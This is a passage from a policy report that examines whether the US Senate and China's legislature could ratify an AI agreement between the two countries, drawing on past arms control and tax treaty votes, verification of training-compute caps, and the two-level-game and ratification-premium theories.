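| 51 (the smallest quorum) | 34 | 18 |

An absent opponent therefore helps a treaty twice as much as an absent supporter harms it. Senators who want to stay away without changing the result can "pair" with senators on the other side. Because of this difference, two supporters pair with one opponent on a treaty.

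Absences do not lower the number of votes needed for cloture (ending debate), which depends on how many senators hold office. If only 88 senators vote, 59 can approve a treaty, but cloture still takes 60.

Low attendance probably hurt a tax treaty with Britain in June 1978. Senators voted 49 to 32 in favor, five votes short of the required two-thirds. Four days later they reconsidered and approved it by 82 to 5. They had added a reservation between the two votes, so better attendance was not the only reason for the change.

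### The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping or using such weapons, on 13 January 1993. Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. The Foreign Relations Committee reported it in 1996, but the Senate ended its debate without a vote. The treaty went back to the committee, whose chairman, Jesse Helms of North Carolina, wanted to defeat it.

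Clinton had a deadline, because the convention would enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* describes the concessions that got the treaty out of committee. The Clinton administration agreed to move the independent arms control agency into the State Department, as part of a reorganisation of the foreign affairs agencies. In return for a floor vote, the two party leaders let Helms write the resolution of ratification. It had 33 conditions, 28 of which the White House had negotiated with Republicans and could accept. The other five were "killer" conditions, meant to stop Clinton from ratifying. Joe Biden, then the committee's senior Democrat, could call a vote to remove each of them, which needed only a majority.

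He removed all five on 24 April. One would have made the United States wait until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had ratified. China deposited its ratification after the United States did, so the condition might have left both waiting. Another told the president to reject inspectors from states that sponsored terrorism or broke American rules on weapons exports. Senators voted only 56 to 44 to remove it. Since 26 senators voted against the convention that day, at least 18 of the 44 who wanted to keep the inspector ban then voted for the convention. In an AI agreement, a similar ban might exclude Chinese inspectors and make mutual inspection impossible.

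The majority leader, Trent Lott, was still undecided about two articles on sharing chemical technology. Clinton wrote to him promising to be ready to withdraw from the convention if other countries abused those articles. Lott announced his support, and the Senate approved the convention by 74 to 26. Clinton deposited the American ratification the next day, four days before the deadline.

### The test ban, 1999

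The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, on 24 September 1996, and Clinton submitted it to the Senate a year later. Helms refused to hold hearings on it for nearly two years. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to Lott asking for hearings, as the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* recounts.

By the end of September, opponents had quietly lined up more than the 34 votes they needed to block the treaty. On 1 October, the Democrats accepted Lott's offer of three hearings in the Armed Services Committee, 14 hours of debate and a vote as early as 12 October. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, describes the offer as "take it or leave it", and the Democrats feared that if they refused, the treaty would not come up again until mid-2001 or later. The Foreign Relations Committee added one hearing.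 By comparison, the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and START I 19, according to White House figures reported by the Arms Control Association.

When the Democrats saw they would lose, they tried to postpone the vote, and more than half the Senate signed a letter supporting delay in principle. But the Senate had set the schedule by unanimous consent and could not easily drop it without the same consent. A small group of conservatives blocked every offer, according to News On 6, an Oklahoma broadcaster. On 13 October the treaty failed by 48 to 51, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it. It was the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had rejected an arms control agreement (Dannheisser, 1999, *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*).

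The 28 conditions negotiated in 1997 gave wavering Republicans a reason to vote yes. In 1999 the White House had less than two weeks to find anything comparable, but could not. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee at the end of 2000, and the Senate has not voted on it again.

### New START, 2010

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Obama submitted it to the Senate five weeks later, when Democrats held the majority and chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee approved it 14 to 4 in September.

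Republican support depended largely on money for American nuclear weapons. The leading Republican negotiator, Jon Kyl of Arizona, argued that a smaller arsenal had to be modern. In May the administration planned to spend about $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain the warheads, and in November it raised the figure to about $85 billion. Kyl still voted against the treaty, but the money and the support of military commanders and former Republican secretaries of state helped win over other Republicans.

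By then the Democrats were short of time. They and their independent allies had 58 seats, but after losses in the November midterms they would have 53 from January. If the Senate did not vote in December, the treaty would return to committee, and supporters would need 14 Republican votes instead of 9, with all 100 senators voting.

John McCain of Arizona proposed striking a passage from the treaty's preamble that linked offensive weapons to missile defence. Supporters defeated the amendment by 59 to 37, because any change to the text would have required Obama to renegotiate with Moscow. To address the same concern without new negotiations, they accepted language on missile defence in the resolution of ratification. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Three Republicans did not vote, so the required two-thirds majority was 65 votes.

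### The tax treaty with Chile, 2010 to 2023

Two months before signing New START, the United States signed a treaty with Chile to stop the two governments from taxing the same income twice. The Senate took more than thirteen years to vote on it, even though hardly any senators opposed it.

Obama didn't submit the tax treaty with Chile to the Senate until May 2012. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it more than once, but Rand Paul of Kentucky refused unanimous consent because he objected that tax treaties gave governments too much access to people's financial records. Senate leaders could have overcome his objection with a cloture vote and some days of debate, but the treaty never seemed worth the floor time. Then Congress rewrote the corporate tax code in 2017, and the Treasury wanted reservations to protect parts of the new law. The Senate finally approved the treaty, with two reservations,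 by 95 to 2 on 22 June 2023. Chile had to accept the reservations before the treaty could enter into force that December.

### Intervals from signature to vote

| Treaty | Signed | Senate vote | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 27 May 1988 | 5½ months | 93–5, approved |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 22 December 2010 | 8½ months | 71–26, approved |
| Test ban | 24 September 1996 | 13 October 1999 | 3 years | 48–51, rejected |
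| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 24 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months | 74–26, approved |
| Chile tax treaty | 4 February 2010 | 22 June 2023 | 13 years 4 months | 95–2, approved |

The size of the final majority is a poor guide to how long a treaty waits for a vote. The INF Treaty and New START moved quickly because the president submitted them promptly and both the committee chairman and the majority leader wanted a vote. The chairman and majority leader need not belong to the president's party. A Democratic Senate approved the INF Treaty in less than six months under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. An AI treaty with that kind of backing could plausibly get a vote within a year. With a chairman like Helms, it could take as long as the chemical weapons treaty did, which is long enough for AI to change greatly. At that pace, the Senate would be voting about now on a US-China treaty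 signed in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

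## Would two-thirds of the Senate vote for an AI agreement with China?

The Senate elected in November 2026 would probably not approve an agreement that capped AI training. It might approve a narrower treaty on reporting incidents or testing models, provided that Trump asked for it. Either would need at least 11 Republican votes, and no Republican senator appears to have called publicly for an AI treaty with China.

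### The count for 2027

Democrats took nine Republican seats on 3 November and will hold a 56–44 majority from January, according to *Democrat Mary Peltola wins US Senate race in Alaska* (WFTV, 2026), an Associated Press report on the last race to finish. The 56 include two senators who caucus with the Democrats (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). The new Senate sits until January 2029, so it would handle any treaty that Trump submits in the rest of his term.

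With all 100 senators voting, the targets are 67 votes for a treaty and 60 to end debate on a statute.

| Democrats voting no | Republicans needed for a treaty | Share of the 44 Republicans | Republicans needed to end debate on a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 36% | 9 |
| 10 | 21 | 48% | 14 |

New START won over 13 Republicans in 2010, about a third of those who voted. An AI treaty could pass with a smaller share of Republicans if every Democrat supported it, but not if five Democrats voted against it. Financial Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reports that Susan Collins of Maine, one of the 13, lost her seat in November. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will be the only one of the 13 still in the Senate.

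Some of the new Democrats could also be hard to win over. The party won in Texas, Kansas, South Carolina and Mississippi, where a senator who backed a treaty with Beijing would probably face criticism for it at the next election. Sherrod Brown of Ohio won only the last two years of a term, so he faces voters again in 2028.

### Where the senators stand

On 23 September, the day before Trump's summit with Xi in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* says they wanted the talks to cover monitoring, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, from the Indian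 news agency IANS, says they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development and compared the task to the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow.

Enikos' *Politico*, a Greek article that relays the American outlet's story, makes the request for a pause sound firmer. It reports that the senators called for a formal agreement that would slow the most advanced systems and potentially pause them on both sides. But the 17 were only about a third of the 47 members then in the Democratic caucus. The other 30 may have disliked the idea of a pause, or of asking Trump for anything. Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to go further than the letter. Hindustan Times' *Hit brakes, ban superintelligence* reports that he called for a treaty that pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence.

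On the day of the letter, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference to demand that Trump keep advanced chips away from China. He accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who had signed Van Hollen's letter, stood beside Schumer. Van Hollen had signed another letter that accused Trump of trading away controls on technology, according to a release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*.

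These positions are consistent, since a senator can want both countries to test their models and still want to deny China the chips to build better ones. But they rule out one obvious bargain, in which Trump relaxes the chip controls and Xi accepts limits on AI. Van Hollen and Warren might well vote against that treaty. Ten Senate Foreign Relations Democrats, including Van Hollen, took a similar position after the Beijing summit in May, when they supported dialogue but said Trump had achieved nothing important with it.

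Trump opposes slowing AI down. A day before the senators wrote to him, he told the UN General Assembly that America was far ahead of China and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, Enikos reports. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised him on AI, argues that nobody could check whether China was complying with an agreement.

Republican senators have mostly talked about winning. Steve Daines of Montana praised the Washington summit and wanted Trump and Xi to work together constructively, but he said it was "very important that we continue to lead", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska have sponsored bills to tighten controls on chips and the machines that make them.

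Josh Hawley of Missouri is more hostile to the companies. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have pressed for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley also wants developers to pay for damage caused by their reckless design of AI agents. Yet liability at home is very different from limits agreed with Beijing, and Hawley told a hearing that he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Some conservatives outside the Senate have argued for a treaty. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the right-leaning Washington Examiner, urged Trump to use the September summit to get one.

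### What the polls can tell senators

In a 2025 Gallup poll, about 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, while 9 per cent wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. The poll's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious reason to look for this answer, since it is a think tank that wants the United States to beat China in technology.

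The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, also commissioned a poll that year. In it, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

Neither question mentioned an agreement with China, and a respondent who wants safety rules at home might still reject Chinese inspectors in Texas. Voters also may not follow the details of a treaty. In a Pew survey shortly before the vote on New START, a majority supported that treaty, but 52 per cent had heard only a little about it and 31 per cent had heard nothing. Senators could probably vote either way on an AI treaty without angering many voters, unless its opponents presented it as a vote about China.

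### Could China cheat without getting caught?

In 1988 Paul Nitze, Ronald Reagan's arms control adviser, told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. By this standard, verification can be effective even if inspectors miss small violations.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because only a few factories can make the best ones and training takes a great many. Cotton's bill would require tracking devices on advanced chips and make exporters report any that are diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0, Roll Call reports. Cotton wants the trackers to stop smuggling, but American officials could also use them to check an agreement. The trackers wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself, so inspectors would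 still have to visit Chinese factories.

If the governments found 98.5 per cent of existing chips, as Plan A's forecasters expect, 150,000 of every 10 million would still be missing. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might manage 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, 150,000 H100s working together would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than five hours. A group of 16, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about five years.

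How easily the missing chips could be found depends largely on whether they are in one place. Together they would draw roughly 200 megawatts, and American intelligence would have a good chance of noticing the power lines and cooling equipment. If China split them among a thousand buildings, each would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket, and no satellite would pick those buildings out. But the machines would have to exchange enormous amounts of data over long distances, which would slow the training and create traffic that someone might detect.

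Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the machines but can't see what they are computing. Chips used to answer customers' questions could also be used to train a forbidden model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then re-run small samples of the training to check whether the record matched the fingerprints. The method would have to work against a government trying to beat it, which is much harder than working in a laboratory demonstration.

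Intelligence agencies can look for what inspectors miss. They may find an undeclared site through satellite images, intercepted messages or an engineer who reveals it. They are much less likely to find a copy of a stolen model or a better training algorithm, which a few people can develop and store on a laptop.

Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a ban on research, and even stronger against the Shenzhen understanding on human control of weapons, because nobody outside a command post can see who approved a strike. It is weaker against a cap on very large training runs, and it hardly matters for an incident channel. If China hid an accident, the United States would get no warning, but it wouldn't have gotten one without the channel either.

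### Would inspections give away secrets?

More inspection makes cheating harder, but it also reveals more to a rival. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. Under an agreement, each side has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that the other can use what it learns to attack it or gain an advantage. If one government needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even when both would be better off with fewer weapons.

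Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Their theory also helps to explain why the superpowers began arms control with limits on missile launchers. Satellites could count silos without revealing how to build the missiles inside.

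AI is harder on both counts. Inspectors would need close access to a data centre to check what it computes. The most valuable thing inside is a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Unlike a missile, the weights could be stolen during an inspection, because a spy would only have to copy a file. A visit could also show where the cooling and power systems are vulnerable to sabotage.

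During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country may protect its secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off its computers. But inspectors at an AI data centre would be there to check the computers.

Engineers have suggested sealed measuring devices that would report only whether a site was within the limits. Scientists have worked on similar devices for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Each government would have to trust that the other had not hidden a transmitter in the device or rigged its readings, so they would probably have to build and test it together, which might take years. A first agreement could avoid this problem by counting chips at factories and at the gates of data centres, which would reveal less but leave more room to cheat. Trump could accept that trade-off, but he has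 said he is not looking to open American AI to China at all.

Secrecy would matter to American companies too. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders in September that Cotton's tracking bill would make customers distrust American products. Companies that oppose such tracking are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

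### Would the United States give up its lead?

Both parties want to keep the American lead in AI. In November 2025, Chris Coons of Delaware, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a resolution on American "primacy in artificial intelligence" with Tom Cotton, a Republican, as a co-sponsor, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). Coons is next in line after Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, who did not seek re-election, so he may become chairman and decide when an AI treaty gets a hearing.

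A single ceiling for both countries would restrict the leader more. American companies would have to stop when they reached it, while Chinese companies could keep improving until they caught up. Senators who make this objection are right about the unequal effect. They could ask for a lower ceiling for China, but Xi would hardly sign a treaty that kept China permanently behind.

Supporters can reply that the American lead is less useful than it looks. Chinese developers narrow it by studying American models, hiring good engineers and sometimes stealing. It also doesn't protect Americans from an American system that escapes its operators. And under a cap, the United States could still hold more chips than China. Its companies could then restart faster if the agreement broke down, so China would have more to lose from cheating openly. This only works if Washington keeps its chip controls, which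 Schumer and Cotton both want and China wants lifted.

A senator who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other should find these replies unconvincing, unless he also doubts that anyone could control it. Senators disagree more about whether superintelligence can be controlled than they do about China. Sanders wants to stop its development because he expects humans to lose control, while Hawley is undecided about the danger and would rather sue the companies.

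### Would the terms go out of date?

A cap set in FLOP would loosen every year as AI methods improved. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, after three years a developer would need only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to match what had once taken more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the Senate took four years and three months, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the cap would be more than 80 times looser by the time it voted.

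Negotiators usually deal with changing technology by putting the details in an annex that a joint commission can update. New START's commission could change the treaty's protocol without a formal amendment if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". In 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used a simplified procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. In its 1997 resolution of ratification, the Senate had asked the president only to notify the Foreign Relations Committee of proposed additions and report on them.

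Officials could put the design of a monitoring device or the format of a report in such an annex, and nobody would expect the Senate to vote again. The FLOP ceiling is different because it is the main obligation. Lowering it from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> would prohibit training that the senators had agreed to allow. A president who accepted that change without the Senate's consent would violate the principle behind the Byrd-Biden condition, which holds the president to the meaning the Senate approved.

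The Senate could consent in advance to limited changes. Its resolution might let the commission move the ceiling by up to a factor of ten after 60 days' notice to the committee, and require a new vote for any larger change. Congress would have to put the same range in the implementing law so that the American regulator could enforce each new ceiling. Some senators would call this a blank cheque. The alternative is a short-term agreement, like the 1972 five-year freeze on missile launchers, but the president would need the votes again at every renewal.

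### Bargaining with Beijing and the Senate at once

Answering a senator's objection can create a new problem with China. More inspectors, for example, would reassure Cotton but alarm Xi. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations as a *two-level game*, in which the president bargains both with the foreign government and with the people at home who must approve the result. He called all the deals that could win approval at home a country's *win-set*. The two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

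Suppose, to use invented numbers, that China's leaders would accept at most ten short-notice inspections a year. If a treaty needed only 51 votes and the 51st most willing senator insisted on at least eight inspections, the two countries could agree on eight, nine or ten. But a treaty needs 67 votes if all senators are present, and the 67th most willing senator might insist on twenty, which China would reject. The two-thirds rule makes the American win-set smaller without changing any senator's opinion.

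A small win-set can help a negotiator. Trump could tell Xi that he would gladly accept ten inspections but the Senate wouldn't. Putnam took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. The tactic is risky because Xi may conclude that the Senate will reject whatever they sign, and to Beijing a rejection might look the same as bad faith. Putnam called it *involuntary defection* when a leader means to keep his word but can't get approval at home.

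### Why hawks can get treaties more cheaply

People often say that only Richard Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader with a hard-line reputation can make peace without looking weak. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that a dove such as Hubert Humphrey, Nixon's opponent in 1968, could also have gone, but that "his ticket would have been more expensive".

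They begin with a mathematical model. Each country spends a share of its resources on its military and consumes the rest. An American politician's satisfaction is:

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *n*)

Here *m* is the American share spent on arms, *n* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician cares about power compared with consumption. Hawks have a high *g*. In the model, the rival keeps a treaty in the safe world and cheats in the dangerous one. The president knows which world he is in, but most senators do not.

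In a hypothetical illustration that is not from the study, both countries spend 0.4 and a treaty would cut that to 0.2, but a rival that cheats would keep spending 0.4.

| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (*g* = 1) | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| Hawk (*g* = 2) | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.47 |

A hawkish president would sign a treaty only if he expected the rival to comply, so senators can infer from his signature that the treaty is safe. They can't infer this from a dovish president's signature, because he wanted to spend less anyway and would sign whether or not he expected the rival to comply.

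A dovish president can solve this by winning over an *endorser*, a senator who knows the subject, has access to the same information as the president and is more hawkish than the senators whose votes will decide the outcome. The endorser asks for something in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't limit. Other senators can still learn from the endorsement even when they see this concession, because a hawk would demand much more to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one. Kreps and colleagues call the extra concessions that doves have to make the *ratification premium*.

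They then looked at 15 major arms control agreements since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and each won at least 93 per cent of the Senate votes cast. Democrats signed six. The Senate approved four of these and rejected one, the test ban, and Jimmy Carter withdrew the other, the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union.

For a closer comparison, the study uses two pairs of nuclear agreements with broadly similar aims. Nixon promised the military new submarines and bombers to win support for SALT I, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had promised what it was "determined to do anyway". For SALT II, Carter needed Sam Nunn of Georgia, a defence expert in his own party. Carter had asked for military spending to grow by 3 per cent a year after inflation, but Nunn and two colleagues wanted at least 4 to 5 per cent. Carter raised his figure to about 4 per cent in December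 1979, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended his chances of getting the treaty ratified.

In the second pair, no senator voted against George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia, although it had no inspection system of its own. New START set a similar limit on warheads and added inspections, but Barack Obama had to promise money for nuclear weapons to get it through. His officials had at least 30 exchanges with Jon Kyl, whose endorsement they most wanted. After Kyl withdrew his support, Bob Corker of Tennessee endorsed the treaty in his place, and Obama kept the spending promises.

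Four cases are too few to establish a general law, and events abroad differed within each pair. Republican senators may also have opposed Obama because he was a Democrat. Kreps and colleagues accept this and say that partisan hostility has the same effect as hawkishness in their model. Their evidence is enough to show how presidents have made concessions to win votes for treaties, but not to separate the concessions made over security concerns from those made because of partisanship.

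### What Trump or his successor would have to pay

Like Nixon, Trump seems well placed to win his party's support for a deal, in his case on AI. He has promised not to slow down, so if he signed a limit, many Republicans would assume he had a good reason. They would also be reluctant to oppose him. If most Democrats wanted the treaty anyway, he could win 11 Republican votes more easily than any Democratic president could.

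But Democrats don't see him as a hawk on China. Schumer and Wyden accuse him of giving up American technology for trade deals. If Democrats think he would sign a poor AI agreement to sell more soybeans, he has the same credibility problem as a dove. He would then need an endorser whom they trust on China, perhaps Coons or Andy Kim of New Jersey, and would probably have to accept a law that stops him from trading away the chip controls. Some Democrats would also prefer to deny him a success before the 2028 election, although a Democratic Senate approved Reagan's INF Treaty in an election year.

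A Democratic president who took office in 2029 would face the full premium, meaning the concessions needed to win over hawkish senators. Obama could win votes for New START by funding warhead factories because the treaty didn't limit them. An AI treaty would leave less outside its limits for a president to offer. If a president won votes by exempting the Pentagon's models from a cap, China would ask for the same exemption, and the treaty would no longer limit the systems that hawks worry about most. Offering more money for ships, cyber defence or intelligence would weaken the treaty less.

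China might also object to the concessions offered to win senators' votes. Kreps and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the foreign government does not respond to such promises, and Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered. But Beijing has already protested against the chip bills, so it could walk away from a treaty if ratification required passing a tighter version of them.

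An AI agreement would also have to satisfy more people. Few interest groups took part in the nuclear debates, but the AI industry already lobbies senators about where its customers' chips may go. A president might have to make one set of promises to the hawks and another to the companies, while keeping Xi in the negotiations. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to push Democratic presidents toward agreements that avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote. In the Senate that sits in January, an agreement submitted to both houses instead would need 4 Republican senators rather than 11.

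## How would China ratify, and could each side rely on the other's consent?

China could probably ratify an AI agreement within months of its leaders deciding they wanted it in force. A committee of the legislature would make the formal decision, and it very rarely rejects what the Communist Party leadership sends it. But the United States could infer little from such a quick approval about whether China would comply, and China has its own reasons to doubt that an American ratification would last.

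### The Chinese procedure

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), has almost 3,000 deputies and meets for about a week each March. Between those meetings, a Standing Committee of roughly 170 members does most of the legislature's work, usually meeting every two months. The constitution gives the Standing Committee the power to ratify or abrogate "treaties and important agreements", as Cai explains in *Chinese Foreign Relations Law* (2017). The committee can do either with the votes of a majority of its members.

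The 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties sets out the steps. Before talks begin, the foreign ministry, or another ministry working with it, drafts the Chinese text and submits it to the State Council for approval. Negotiators must return to the State Council for any major change. After signature, the State Council examines the treaty and refers it to the Standing Committee, which decides whether to ratify it. The president then carries out that decision, a role Cai calls "more of a rubber stamp." Xi's real power over treaties comes from his other posts, as head of the Party and chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces.

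Under the 1990 law, the Standing Committee must decide on six classes of agreement:

- treaties of friendship, peace and other political treaties;
- agreements on territory and borders;
- agreements on judicial assistance and extradition;
- agreements that conflict with Chinese law;
- agreements whose parties have decided that they need ratification;
- any others that need ratification.

A cap on AI training might count as a political treaty, and it might conflict with existing Chinese law. It would almost certainly fall into the fifth class anyway, because American negotiators who planned to go to the Senate would put a ratification clause in the text. Smaller agreements could take an easier route:

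| Agreement | Likely Chinese route | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods between two agencies | Agreement in a ministry's name | The ministry, or the State Council if the matter is important |
| Incident channel between governments | Approval, or only filing for the record | The State Council |
| Verified cap on training | Ratification | The Standing Committee |

The two countries can use different procedures to approve an agreement. If their domestic requirements differ, the law lets the agreement take effect once each country has completed its own procedure and notified the other by diplomatic note. China could therefore ratify as a treaty an agreement that the United States had approved by statute.

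The 1990 law does not mention the Party in any of these steps. The State Council added a role for the Party in regulations that took effect in January 2023. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), before officials conclude a treaty that touches vital national interests, they must report it to the Party's Central Committee. The regulations also list ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee. They set time limits for steps such as submitting a treaty to the State Council, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022). A 2023 law, published in Xinhua's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), places all foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership" and leaves strategy to a central body for foreign affairs,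 which Xi chairs.

### Where the delay comes from

American presidents negotiate first and then look for votes, whereas China's leadership approves the terms before anyone signs and controls the bodies that vote afterwards. Cai contrasts American checks and balances with a Chinese system of "cooperation and coordination" between state organs. He quotes Deng Xiaoping, who led China through the 1980s, praising a system in which the leadership's decisions are "promptly implemented without interference from any other quarters".

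The Standing Committee handles many treaties. The NPC Standing Committee (2023) reported to the March 2023 session that it had made decisions on 14 treaties and important agreements. But some treaties wait years before they reach it. On 30 October 2022 the committee ratified the Beijing Convention on crimes against civil aviation, twelve years after China signed it in September 2010, according to China Justice Observer's *China Ratifies Convention on the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2022). The same day it approved a treaty with the Republic of the Congo on criminal cases, which China Justice Observer's *China-Congo Bilateral Treaty on Judicial Assistance in Criminal Matters Ratified* (2022) dates to July 2016. Neither was obviously controversial, so most likely officials had more urgent things to do.

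An AI agreement would get more attention, but more officials would have to agree on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks began, lists several bodies with a stake in AI: the internet regulator, the ministries for industry, science and foreign affairs, the economic planning commission, two security ministries and the armed forces. China has no agency with clear authority to judge how dangerous an advanced model is. The foreign ministry could draft a clause on dangerous capabilities but would need others to tell it which Chinese models the clause covered. The Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce several narrow arrangements rather than a single arms control treaty.

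The armed forces' agreement could be the hardest to get. They answer to the Central Military Commission, not to the State Council, which approves the negotiating draft. If Washington asked to inspect military data centres, Chinese diplomats couldn't agree on their own, and Xi would probably have to decide. American negotiators should therefore expect long pauses during the talks, followed by a quick ratification vote.

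China also delays ratification when it wants the other side to act first. The Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but China did not deposit its ratification until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. The committee voted on the Paris climate agreement on 3 September 2016, less than five months after signature, and Xi and Barack Obama handed over their countries' documents together that same day.

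### The test ban

China signed the test ban treaty in September 1996, on the same day as the United States. Its government sent the treaty to the NPC a few years later and has repeatedly said it supports the treaty, but China still hasn't ratified it three decades after signing.

The Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 gave Beijing a good reason to wait. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, including China and the United States, so Chinese ratification would achieve little while the Senate refuses. China may also have military reasons. It has carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so its weapons designers have far less data to work from, and some may want to keep the option of testing.

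An AI agreement could get stuck in the same way. China would probably wait for the Senate to vote before ratifying, so if the Senate never voted, the Standing Committee wouldn't either. China may also be reluctant to accept a permanent freeze because it is again the country that is behind, this time in AI.

### Beijing's doubts about the United States

China was a party to the Iran nuclear deal, so it saw first-hand how an American commitment can end. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China and four other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran would keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years and admit international inspectors. The State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement but a set of political commitments, and that nobody had signed it.

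Donald Trump left the deal on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He restored the American sanctions, and in 2019 his administration also punished Chinese companies for buying and shipping Iranian oil. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade than the agreed 3.67 per cent.

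Before the Iran nuclear deal was finished, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". They meant that only a treaty would last, but presidents have left treaties too, and the Senate has no vote on withdrawal.

The leading case involved China. In December 1978, as part of recognising the government in Beijing, Jimmy Carter gave a year's notice that he would end the American defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed Congress's consent. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court ruled for Carter. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed without hearing argument. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should leave to the president and Congress. Lewis Powell thought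 the suit was premature because Congress as a body had not yet opposed Carter. Only William Brennan would have upheld the withdrawal itself.

The Court therefore never decided whether a president may leave a treaty on his own, but presidents have kept doing so. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, though the Senate had approved both almost unanimously. Each treaty required six months' notice, which is more warning than Iran got, but AI can advance a lot in that time.

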